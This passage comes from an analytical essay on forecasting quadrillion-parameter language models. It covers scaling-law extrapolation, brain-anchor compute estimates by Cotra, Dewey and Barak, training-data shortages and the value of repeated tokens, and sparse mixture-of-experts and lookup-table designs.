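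The formula starts to fail well below that scale. With 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about the compute that Chinchilla used, a developer could train 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or a trillion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The printed formula gives a loss of 0.35 for the first model and 0.28 for the second, so the better model is the one with only a tenth of a token per parameter. This contradicts the rising ratio of tokens to parameters that Li and colleagues derive from their fit. Rounding in the printed constants affects the exact values, but the form of the equation makes the loss vanish in very large models. Farseer therefore can't provide a compute estimate for a quadrillion-parameter model.

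### Tests beyond the fitted range

Despite these problems, several predictions have held up over shorter distances.

| Prediction | Distance beyond the fitted runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues: best size for Gopher's budget | 190 times the largest fixed budget | Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was four times larger |
| Li and colleagues: loss of a 25.1-billion-parameter model | 3.9 times the largest fitted model | Error of 0.47 percent |
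| Saunders and colleagues: loss at 10^20 FLOP | 10 times the compute | Predicted 2.74 nats, measured 2.76 |
| Chen and colleagues: loss of a 7.4-billion-parameter model | 8 times the compute | On the predicted curve |

Farseer's average error across six test points, including the 25.1-billion-parameter model, was 0.50 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for the 2022 formula fitted to the same data. Li and colleagues also measured how Farseer's error depended on the distance of extrapolation by predicting the loss of the 6.4-billion-parameter models from smaller ones. The error was 0.06 percent when the fit included models of up to 5.4 billion parameters and 0.60 percent when it included only those of up to 1.9 billion. The error grew tenfold as the gap in model size increased from 1.2-fold to 3.4-fold, although the second fit also used fewer models.

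An accurate prediction of loss doesn't prove that every part of a fit is right. Saunders and colleagues' prediction for 10^20 FLOP missed by less than 1 percent, but their separate fit of the 2022 formula put the unavoidable loss at about 2.7 nats. An ordinary transformer they trained on the same text had already reached 2.67 at 10^19 FLOP. They describe that fit as degenerate, since it estimated five constants from 19 runs.

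Three of the four tests in the table check a predicted loss, which reveals little about the best model size. The loss is nearly flat around the optimum, so a model half or twice the best size still lands close to the predicted curve. Testing the size exponent directly would require training models of several sizes at each of several large budgets, and developers rarely pay for that. Meta extrapolated its fit by a factor of 3,800, the furthest of any example here, but used the result to choose the size of its flagship model. To check that choice, it would have had to train models of other sizes with the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Llama 3 rule, a quadrillion-parameter model would need 6.8 orders of magnitude more compute than that.

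## Forecasts that start from the size of the brain

Scaling laws give the best model size for a compute budget, but they don't show which size would matter. Many forecasters based that size on the number of synapses in the human brain, which is between 100 trillion and a quadrillion. The range comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take To Match The Human Brain?*, Carlsmith's (2020) review of the neuroscience for the foundation Open Philanthropy. If one parameter is equivalent to one synapse, as the 2021 retrospective assumed, a network needs 100 trillion to a quadrillion parameters to have as many connections as a human brain.

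### Does a parameter do a synapse's work?

Synapses and parameters have similar jobs. A synapse scales a signal by a strength that experience can change, and a parameter scales one by an amount set in training. They may also work at similar rates. Cotra (2020) notes in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that a synapse carries a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a language model that keeps pace with a person would use each parameter a few times a second.

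Cotra also doubted that the network designs of 2020 were much more efficient than what natural selection had produced. She cited a comparison by the researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human-made devices tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. If networks are similarly inefficient, one parameter per synapse could be too few.

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak saw no reason to expect a network to have the same ability per parameter as a brain has per synapse. The two are built very differently, and networks seem to make up for weaker reasoning by absorbing huge amounts of data, which takes more parameters.

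Brains and networks also differ greatly in how much experience they get for their size. Cotra puts the time from birth to peak productivity at about a billion seconds, so a person has by then 100,000 to a million synapses for every second lived. GPT-3 processed nearly two tokens for every parameter. The brain doesn't need data in the proportions that scaling laws prescribe for transformers. A forecast that takes a model's size from the brain and its data requirements from transformers therefore combines properties of two different systems.

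Daniel Dewey, in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), raises a problem with forecasting from synapse counts. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify a separate setting for each of 100 trillion synapses. Evolution can't have tuned them one by one, so a model many orders of magnitude smaller might perform as well. But Dewey also argues that evolution may have got more out of each connection than an efficient training run would, because every extra neuron uses energy and adds weight to an animal, while a long evolutionary history does neither.

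### How Cotra derived a parameter count

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. That depended partly on how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. She gave the most weight to three estimates that assume an ordinary neural network somewhat less efficient than the brain.

These estimates start from computation, which she considered easier to compare across designs than parameter counts. Her central figure for the brain is 10^15 operations per second. She allowed the network ten times as much, or 10^16 operations per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the network takes to do what a person does in one second.

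To convert operations into parameters, she needed the number of operations per parameter per second. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. From synapse firing rates, reading speeds and human reaction times, she judged that 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. Dividing 10^16 operations per second by that range gives between 10 trillion and 100 quadrillion parameters.

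Within that range she favored smaller sizes, because models with fewer parameters need less data and researchers would try to economize. She settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second, so her distribution centers on 300 trillion parameters. A quadrillion is only about three times that. A dense transformer that performs two operations per parameter per token and reads four words a second would have about 900 trillion parameters at 10^16 operations per second.

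Cotra remarked that her central figure is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. This agreement only weakly supports the synapse comparison, because estimates of the brain's computation can start from synapses. In an example about mice, Cotra converted a trillion synapses into a trillion operations per second. Converting synapses to operations at that rate, then multiplying by 10 and dividing by 30, gives roughly the original number of synapses.

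### From parameters to training compute

Cotra's formula for training compute is

C = F × H × K × P^α

Here, F is the number of operations per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train them. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time the model must run to get one data point on whether it is doing better or worse. H is about one token for predicting the next word. Cotra thought H might be months or years for learning new skills as efficiently as a person does, because natural selection could act on an animal's learning ability only over a generation.

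She illustrated the data rule with a model that learns to play unfamiliar video games, for which she used 1,700 × P^0.8 data points, where P is the number of parameters. At this rate, a model ten times as large needs about six times as much data. (The printed calculation uses 10^11, the model's operations per second, in place of P, but its answer, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is correct for the 3 billion parameters she had assumed.)

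For 300 trillion parameters, the rule gives about 650 trillion data points. At 10^16 operations per subjective second and a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of Cotra's short range, training takes 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Cotra combined probability distributions instead of single values, and the median she reported for short horizons is about 20 times lower, at 10^31 FLOP. Even that would have cost $100 trillion at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020.

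The table shows her medians for all six estimates.

| Estimate | Parameters | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, horizon around 32 seconds | About 300 trillion | 10^31 FLOP |
| Neural network, horizon around 9 hours | About 300 trillion | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Neural network, horizon around a year | About 300 trillion | 10^38 FLOP |
| Genome | About 750 million | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |
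| Human lifetime | Not specified | 10^28 FLOP |
| Evolution | Not specified | 10^41 FLOP |

The lifetime estimate starts from the 10^24 operations a brain performs in its first 32 years, and the evolution estimate starts from all the computation in animal nervous systems since neurons appeared. Neither estimate depends on the size of a model. The genome estimate assumes one parameter for each byte of the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build such a model, because it would have to perform millions of operations with each parameter, whereas ordinary networks perform at most about a hundred.

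The three neural-network rows have the same central size, but their compute differs by a factor of ten million. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. When she released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numbers as "very much in flux" and said many inputs were not settled.

### The effect of the 20-token rule

Cotra wrote before Hoffmann and colleagues revised the data rule in 2022. The effect of the revision can be illustrated with a quadrillion-parameter model that learns by predicting text, so that one data point is one token.

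| Data rule | Tokens | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's example, 1,700 × P^0.8 | 1.7 quadrillion | 1.0 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 20 quadrillion | 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP |

The revised rule requires about 12 times as much text as Cotra's, and therefore about 12 times as much compute. The gap widens with model size because, under the revised rule, data grows in proportion to parameters. For a model as large as GPT-3, the revised rule requires only twice as much text.

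The researcher Jacob Hilton made a similar calculation in a discussion that nostalgebraist (2022) started soon after the 2022 paper appeared. Hilton estimated that if transformative models had to be 100,000 times larger than current ones, they would need about ten times more compute than Cotra's exponent implied. This would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone who relied on the neural-network estimates.

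Nostalgebraist found this result odd. The 2022 paper had shown developers how to get better performance from the same compute, which should bring capable AI closer. In Cotra's framework it delays capable AI, because she set the model's size by how much computation a brain performs. However good smaller models become, the forecast date doesn't arrive until someone can train a model that uses enough computation when it runs. Another participant suggested lowering the assumed number of parameters, which would be the natural correction, but the brain comparison offers no way to work out by how much. Nostalgebraist added that Cotra had given substantial probability to data growing in proportion to model size or faster, so the revision departs less from her assumptions than the single exponent of 0.8 suggests.

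### Dewey's estimate from future budgets

Dewey started with money and used the brain only as a check. The largest training runs of 2020 cost a few million dollars. Dewey supposed that future runs might cost between $1 billion, about a year's running costs for the Large Hadron Collider, and $100 billion, on the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and Dewey expected it to buy between 10^19 and 10^23 within 20 to 50 years. Multiplying the two ranges gives budgets of 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP.

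Dewey converted each budget into a model size with the same 2020 formula that *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used, in which the best size for a language model grows as C^0.57. Dewey varied this exponent from 0.5 to 0.67 to cover other tasks, and also varied the formula's other constants, which gave a wide range of sizes for each budget.

As a check, Dewey applied the formula to GPT-3's compute and got 127 billion parameters; the actual number is 175 billion. His result corresponds to ten operations per parameter per token. With the usual six, the formula gives 170 billion.

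The table applies the formula to Dewey's budgets, with the constants for language and six operations, and compares it with the 2022 rule.

| Training compute | Best size, Dewey's formula | Best size, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 66 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 10^31 FLOP | 3.5 quadrillion | 290 trillion |
| 10^34 FLOP | 190 quadrillion | 9 quadrillion |

Under either rule, a model with a quadrillion parameters is possible within the range of budgets, but the 2022 rule requires a budget in the upper half of that range. In a note added in 2022, Dewey wrote that the estimate already felt out of date and that the scaling analysis did not account for Chinchilla.

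Dewey then asked how large a model would have to be to match the brain on any task a person can do in a second or less. Based on Carlsmith's review, he estimated that the brain performs 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. At ten operations per parameter, a model that performed as many operations in one pass as the brain does in a second would have 1 trillion to 10 quadrillion parameters. Dewey roughly doubled these figures, to between 2 trillion and 20 quadrillion, because a model trained with the best use of compute has to be larger than a fully trained one to reach the same loss.

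The range resembles Cotra's, but Dewey meant each figure as an upper bound. Each bound assumes that the brain devotes its whole capacity to a single task and has learned that task as well as possible, which Dewey considered very unlikely. He expected much smaller models to be enough for many tasks, and thought one-second steps could be chained into longer reasoning. Since Dewey and Cotra both relied on Carlsmith, their similar ranges are not independent evidence for a quadrillion parameters.

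### Barak's costing of 10 to 100 trillion parameters

Barak asked what it would cost to scale up language models until they could replace workers in many professions. He guessed that this might take 10 to 100 trillion parameters. The lower end came mainly from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks on which scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Fully solving the benchmark seemed to require at least ten times the half-trillion parameters of Google's PaLM. The upper end matches a common estimate for the brain, which Barak called hand-wavy.

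He took GPT-3 as a model with about 0.1 trillion parameters that cost $5 million to train. Following Hoffmann and colleagues, he assumed that cost grows with the square of size. A model with X trillion parameters is 10X times as large as GPT-3 and costs 100X² times as much:

Cost = $500 million × X²

This gives $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion, at 2022 prices. The same formula gives $500 trillion for a quadrillion. Barak thought that a system costing more than $100 billion might never be built, which would limit models to about 14 trillion parameters until training became cheaper.

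These costs are too low by the rule Barak was applying, because he scaled up from GPT-3, which was trained on too little text for its size, and so assumed too little text for the larger models as well. At 20 tokens per parameter and GPT-3's price per FLOP, training a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost about $190 billion, and $100 billion would pay for only about 7 trillion parameters.

### What the 2026 reassessment found

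Cotra's full model put the arrival of transformative AI in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks why that date now looks much too late. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Cotra's model and of Tom Davidson's 2023 update with Epoch AI's data on what had happened since 2020.

Both forecasters came close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper. They did not account for training runs getting longer, which added to the growth in compute. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reduce the compute needed for a given result. They had assumed about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's figure was about 200 percent. Compute and better methods together had improved AI training 10.7-fold a year, compared with a forecast of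 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. In that study, the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers couldn't optimize for it directly. Alexander points to later research suggesting that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image classification. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

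Alexander also considers the short horizon ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are working through tasks that take hours. This inference is shaky, since the length of task a model can finish isn't the same as the amount of experience behind one training data point. He argues that the choice of horizon mattered little anyway, because the long and short horizons roughly cancelled out. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast.

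Alexander did not find the parameter count wrong, but he did not test it, either himself or with the figures he took from Crox. He says the anchors fit his impression of how far AI has come and how far it has to go, which is a judgment about compute, not model size. Cotra's 300 trillion parameters described a model built with 2020 methods. Developers have since changed those methods, so even a transformative model of known size would not show whether she was right.

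## What a shortage of training data does to model size

A forecast that bases a model's size on the brain must also account for the text needed to train it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with a quadrillion parameters needs 20 quadrillion tokens. The largest training sets that developers have disclosed contain 36 to 40 trillion tokens, about a five-hundredth as many.

A developer who runs short of text can repeat it or put the spare compute into a larger model. A data shortage can therefore increase the best model size.

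### How much data exists

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the supply of training data in an analysis of how far training could grow by 2030. Its central figure for the indexed web was 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. Datasets already compiled held perhaps 100 trillion, and private data might raise the total to 3 quadrillion.

Images and video add to the supply of training data if a model can learn from them as it does from text. Epoch AI assumed that there are about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, and that each image or second equals 22 tokens. That gives roughly 400 trillion tokens. Audio would add 50 to 100 trillion.

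Epoch AI's final estimate was 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion "effective" tokens by 2030. The upper end equals what a dense quadrillion-parameter model needs, but it rests on generous assumptions. Epoch AI's illustration starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, doubles the sum for growth by 2030, discards 80 percent as poor quality, and assumes ten training passes over the rest. Only 2.4 quadrillion tokens are distinct, and the calculation counts a token's tenth appearance as equal to its first.

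Later estimates are lower. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of training, puts the public web archive Common Crawl at about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. In the 2026 discussion of Farseer, the forecaster who defended a stable ratio of tokens to parameters assumed up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. That amount of text fits Epoch AI's central figure of 500 trillion tokens, since discarding 80 percent of them leaves 100 trillion.

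| Supply | Tokens | Dense model at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Largest disclosed training sets | 36 to 40 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Forecaster's assumption, 2026 | 200 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 240 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Indexed web, central estimate | 500 trillion | 25 trillion |
| Effective tokens by 2030 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion | 20 trillion to 1 quadrillion |

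Unique data is also hard to define. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that very large collections of text may repeat the same facts in many different wordings. Others replied that scaling laws already reflect this, because researchers measure them on ordinary text. But those laws assume that the next trillion tokens resemble the last, and developers have probably used their best text first.

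### Code, images and synthetic data

There is some evidence that other kinds of data can replace ordinary text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, mixed Python code into the training text and found that it could double the effective number of tokens, even when the model was tested only on natural language. Epoch AI cited a gain from combining speech with text, but found too little research to conclude that training on images and sound makes a model better at language.

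Epoch AI excluded synthetic data, which AI models generate, from its range. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the result. A developer can generate many solutions to a programming problem, run them and keep those that pass the tests. Meta used synthetic data in Llama 3.1 for tool use and long documents, where good human examples are scarce. Epoch AI estimated that generating a full training set this way might take about as much compute as the training itself. It called that estimate very speculative, and knew of no leading model whose initial training had relied on the method. Training heavily on model output can also make later models worse, an effect known as model collapse.

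### What a repeated token is worth

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes through the training text (epochs). In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens for four epochs. Its final loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

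To describe the results, they replaced D in the 2022 loss formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The first few repeats add almost as much as new text, but the benefit of each further pass shrinks toward zero. Four passes are equivalent to 3.7 times the unique text and 16 passes to 10.5 times, and the total can't exceed 16 times however many passes are made. With 200 trillion unique tokens, the limit is equivalent to 3.2 quadrillion tokens, less than a sixth of what a dense quadrillion-parameter model needs.

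*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) points out that another pass over the data can make a model worse, because a model that sees the same text too often overfits. This formula doesn't allow for that. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen overfitting in their own runs but left it out of the formula because they expected that developers could prevent it with regularization (techniques that discourage a model from memorizing its training text).

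Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the formula as a separate term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

D here counts every token the model processes, including repeats. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. Fitting it to models of 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters gave P = 0.023. This formula explained 95 percent of the variation in loss on runs with more than one pass, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data formula. It also did better on the 2023 runs.

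Lovelace and colleagues then tested weight decay at ten times the usual strength. Weight decay is a kind of regularization that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. The stronger setting cut P by about 70 percent, so regularization prevents much of the harm, as Muennighoff and colleagues expected, but not all of it.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition without assuming a formula. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on repeated text and found how much new text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a new token after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. The extra passes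 made the model worse in about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text.

When the amount of text stayed the same, larger models did best with fewer passes over it. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

These experiments mostly repeat the whole collection evenly. Repeating only part of it is riskier. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeating a medium-sized portion many times does more damage than repeating a large portion a few times or a small one very often.

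### Splitting the shortfall

Suppose a developer has a budget of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. With unlimited text, the 20-token rule gives a model of 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The developer has only 1.25 trillion tokens, a sixteenth of that, and still wants to use the whole budget.

| Choice | Parameters | Passes | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeat | 1 trillion | 16 | 20 trillion |
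| Split equally | 4 trillion | 4 | 5 trillion |
| Only enlarge | 16 trillion | 1 | 1.25 trillion |

All three choices use the same compute. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the increase in size times the number of passes must equal the shortfall, here 16. The forecaster in the 2026 discussion proposed making both factors equal to the square root of the shortfall.

When compute is split optimally between parameters and training tokens, one percent more parameters helps as much as one percent more tokens. Repeated tokens help less than new ones, so when new text runs short, the best split shifts toward a larger model.

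The equal split makes very large models look much closer, because they become optimal with far less compute. When the text supply is fixed, the optimal model size grows with compute as C^0.75, slightly faster than under the discarded 2020 law. With 200 trillion unique tokens, a dense quadrillion-parameter model would be the best size at 5.6 × 10^30 FLOP and 4.6 passes over the data. That is about a twentieth of the 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP that the 20-token rule gives. The forecaster's projection for 2031 uses the equal split, which makes its model four times larger.

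The forecaster based the rule on an unnamed paper from May 2026. The date, compute scale and type of measurement match the paper by Lovelace and colleagues. That paper doesn't state the rule, but it argues that beyond some point compute is better spent on a larger model than on more passes. It gives the best size and number of passes for several small budgets, which can be compared with an equal split. The table gives the shortfall and the increase in size relative to the paper's formula for unlimited text.

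| Unique tokens | Compute | Shortfall | Increase in size | Passes | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10^19 FLOP | 8 | 1.7 | 5 | 2.8 each |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 FLOP | 10 | 3.4 | 3 | 3.2 each |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 FLOP | 12 | 6.2 | 2 | 3.5 each |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 FLOP | 12 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.4 each |
| 250 million | 10^19 FLOP | 16 | 6.8 | 2 | 4.0 each |

Only one of the five rows is close to an equal split. In the other four, the number of passes falls as the budget grows and the increase in size makes up for a growing share of the shortfall, a trend the equal-split rule doesn't include. The rule fits better against a different baseline. With strong weight decay, 500 million tokens and 3 × 10^19 FLOP, the paper's formula gives 2.5 billion parameters and four passes. The 20-token rule would give 500 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, so the formula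 handles a 20-fold shortfall with a model five times larger and four passes over the data.

The table's entries are also predictions. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model their formula gave for each budget but did not test nearby sizes. For three of the five budgets, they also trained the models that two older formulas recommended, and their own models did better. In one case, with 250 million tokens and ordinary weight decay, doubling the budget from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP raised the recommended size from 700 million to 3 billion parameters, but the larger model's predictions were slightly worse.

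Their formula doesn't favor an equal split at the scale of the invented example either. With the constants for ordinary weight decay, it predicts an avoidable loss of 0.34 nats for 16 passes, 0.28 for the equal split and 0.06 for the single pass with 16 trillion parameters. The penalty depends on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, so it stays the same when both grow together, while the benefit of processing more tokens shrinks. Taken literally, the formula implies that developers of large models should hardly repeat text at all.

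Chai and Xiong reach nearly the opposite result. In their fit, when the amount of unique text is fixed, the best model size grows with compute as about C^0.52 and the number of passes over the text as C^0.47. The best ratio stays between 16 and 24 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, compared with about 25 when all the text is new. For a given compute budget, a shortage of text therefore makes the best model at most about 25 percent larger, and repeating the text makes up for nearly all of the shortfall.

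This continues only until about five or six passes. After that, using more compute for either a larger model or more repetition raises the loss. At that limit, with a billion unique tokens, the best model had 297 million parameters, or 3.4 unique tokens per parameter. If the same ratio held for 200 trillion tokens, no dense model above about 60 trillion parameters would be worth training. This estimate extrapolates to 200,000 times as much text, so it isn't conclusive.

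Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier given different advice, concluding that the number of passes should grow somewhat faster than model size. Lovelace and colleagues traced this to the constants in the loss formula, which came from DeepMind's runs and explained only 71 percent of the variation in the 2023 single-pass runs. Constants refitted to those runs explained 99 percent and reversed the advice. But Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice directly, using 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP and 25 billion unique tokens. The smaller model, with 27 percent fewer parameters, reached the lower loss. That compute budget is several hundred times larger than any in the table above.

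The experiments support repeating text a few times, but their results differ on how much larger the model should be. The forecaster also cautioned that measurements around 10^19 FLOP provide little evidence about budgets ten orders of magnitude larger.

### What more parameters add when the text is fixed

Even if scarce text makes a larger model the best use of a compute budget, the gain may be very small. If a model processes 200 trillion tokens once each, increasing its size from 100 trillion to a quadrillion parameters raises training compute from 1.2 × 10^29 to 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP. In the 2022 loss formula, this changes only the term for limited model size.

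With the original constants, ten times more parameters would cut the term for limited model size from 0.0073 to 0.0033 nats. This drop of 0.004 nats means the model would give the correct next token a probability about 0.4 percent higher on average. The term for limited text would stay at 0.035 nats (or 0.041 with the exponent rounded as in the printed paper). By this formula, 50 percent more text would help about as much as ten times more parameters.

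With the corrected constants, the gain is 0.0036 nats and the data term is 0.012, so matching the gain would take about 2.6 times as much text. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted the formula to three other sets of runs, two of their own and the one from 2023.

| Runs behind the constants | Gain from 100 trillion to a quadrillion parameters | Data term at 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, original fit | 0.0040 nats | 0.035 nats |
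| DeepMind, corrected fit | 0.0036 nats | 0.012 nats |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.0046 nats | 0.016 nats |
| Lovelace and colleagues, general web text | 0.0068 nats | 0.0038 nats |
| Lovelace and colleagues, educational web text | 0.0029 nats | 0.0024 nats |

The rows come from different texts and tokenizers, so small differences between them mean little. The gain from size is below 0.01 nats in all five. The data term varies 15-fold, and in the last two rows the gain from size exceeds everything more text could still add. The formula therefore can't show whether data would be the main limit at this scale.

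The small gain isn't certain either. A quadrillion parameters is more than 60,000 times the size of DeepMind's largest model, which had 16 billion. Changing α by 0.02, its standard error in the corrected fit, would roughly double or halve the size term if the other constants stayed the same. The quadrillion-parameter model would also have only 0.2 tokens per parameter, and the formula's predictions were too optimistic for the DeepMind runs with the least text for their size.

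The form of the equation matters even more than the constants. Under the 2022 formula, a larger model trained on a fixed amount of text always has a lower loss, but experiments show that the loss can rise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes models trained on 200 million tokens, with the number of passes over the data tuned for each model size. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Those two models had 0.14 and 0.33 unique tokens per parameter, and a quadrillion-parameter model with 200 trillion unique tokens would have 0.2.

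*Practical Scaling Laws* builds this upturn into a formula by adding a term for overfitting, c × N^γ/D^δ, where D counts only unique examples and c, γ and δ are fitted constants. With unlimited compute, the best model size is the one beyond which the overfitting term grows faster than the term for limited size shrinks. A larger model does worse however long it trains. In a test with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best network had about 250,000 parameters.

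Better methods can move that point. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that heavy regularization and ensembling (combining the predictions of several models) continue to improve data efficiency well after ordinary training has begun to overfit. Ensembling adds parameters without making any single model larger, so it is another way to use compute when text is scarce.

Repeating the text wouldn't help the quadrillion-parameter model if the penalty measured in small models applied to it. By the simple formula of Lovelace and colleagues, a second pass through the 200 trillion tokens would add 0.12 nats to the loss, about 30 times the reduction from the tenfold increase in size under the 2022 formula. Their more elaborate formula, which has four fitted constants in the penalty and matches their own runs best, puts the penalty at 29 nats. That is nearly three times the total loss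 of a model that guessed at random among the 32,000 tokens in their vocabulary, which would be 10.4 nats.

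## Total and active parameters in sparse models

The compute estimates for a quadrillion parameters have so far assumed a dense model. In *The AI Brick Wall*, Patel (2023) estimated that compute-optimal training on Nvidia A100 chips would cost about $300 million for a dense model with 1 trillion parameters and $30 billion for one with 10 trillion. Even with a million A100s, the larger run would take more than two years. He put the practical limit for dense models on that hardware between those two sizes.

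A sparse model needs less compute than a dense model of the same size because it uses only some of its parameters on each token. Its total parameters are all the ones it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses on a given token. A model with a quadrillion total parameters can take far less compute to train than one with a quadrillion active parameters.

### How a mixture of experts works

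Most sparse language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. In a model like GPT-3, the feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces each of them with many networks of the same kind, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses among them. A token passes through such a layer as follows:

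1. The token arrives as a list of numbers from the attention step.
2. The router multiplies this list by a table with one row per expert, which gives every expert a score.
3. The layer selects the few experts with the highest scores.
4. Only those experts process the token.
5. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores, and passes the sum to the next layer.

Every layer has its own router and experts and chooses afresh for each token.

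In a layer with a width of 1,000, attention has about 4 million parameters and the feed-forward network about 8 million. Replacing the feed-forward network with 64 experts of the same size brings the total to 516 million. If each token uses two experts, the layer has 20 million active parameters per token, 4 million in attention and 16 million in the experts. One expert in 32 is active, but the sparsity ratio (total parameters divided by active parameters) is only about 26, because every token uses the attention parameters.

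Training compute depends on the active parameters, since an expert that does not process a token performs no operations for it. N in the 6ND rule therefore counts only active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared the rule's estimates with a count of the operations in each part of the network and found them close at every level of sparsity.

The memory a sparse model needs depends on its total parameter count. The model routes different tokens to different experts, so a large batch uses nearly all of them, and the computer has to keep every expert in memory it can access quickly. Kimi K2, a Chinese model described in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), has 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active ones, a ratio of about 32. Each of its sparse layers routes a token to eight of 384 experts.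 Processing a token takes about as much arithmetic as in a dense model with 32.6 billion parameters, but storing the model at one byte per parameter takes more than a terabyte.

Routers are hard to train. Training normally makes small adjustments, but a small change in a score usually doesn't change which experts the layer selects. Weighting the experts' outputs by their scores solves this problem, because each score then affects the result and training can adjust it. A router may also send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the others with little to learn from. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, prevent this by adding a bias to each expert's score and raising it when the expert has received too few tokens.

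### Parameters in lookup tables

Lookup tables can add parameters with even less computation. Every language model already has one, the embedding table. GPT-3's has about 50,000 rows of 12,288 numbers, or roughly 600 million parameters. For each incoming token, the computer copies a single row and does no arithmetic with the rest. A table with a thousand times as many rows would take a thousand times as much memory, but reading from it would take almost the same amount of computation.

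*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduces Engram, a much larger table of this kind. At each position in the text, Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last few tokens into row numbers, then adds the contents of those rows to the model's calculation at certain layers. Unrelated phrases can be assigned to the same row, so Engram uses several formulas and several tables. It also scales down the retrieved numbers when they don't fit what the model has computed from the wider context.

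Cheng and colleagues tested whether such a table is a better use of parameters than more experts. They held total and active parameters fixed at a ratio of about 10 and divided the inactive parameters between experts and table. The best models had 20 to 25 percent of the inactive parameters in the table. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.725 to 1.711. A model with only a table and no inactive experts did worse, because a stored row can't replace computation.

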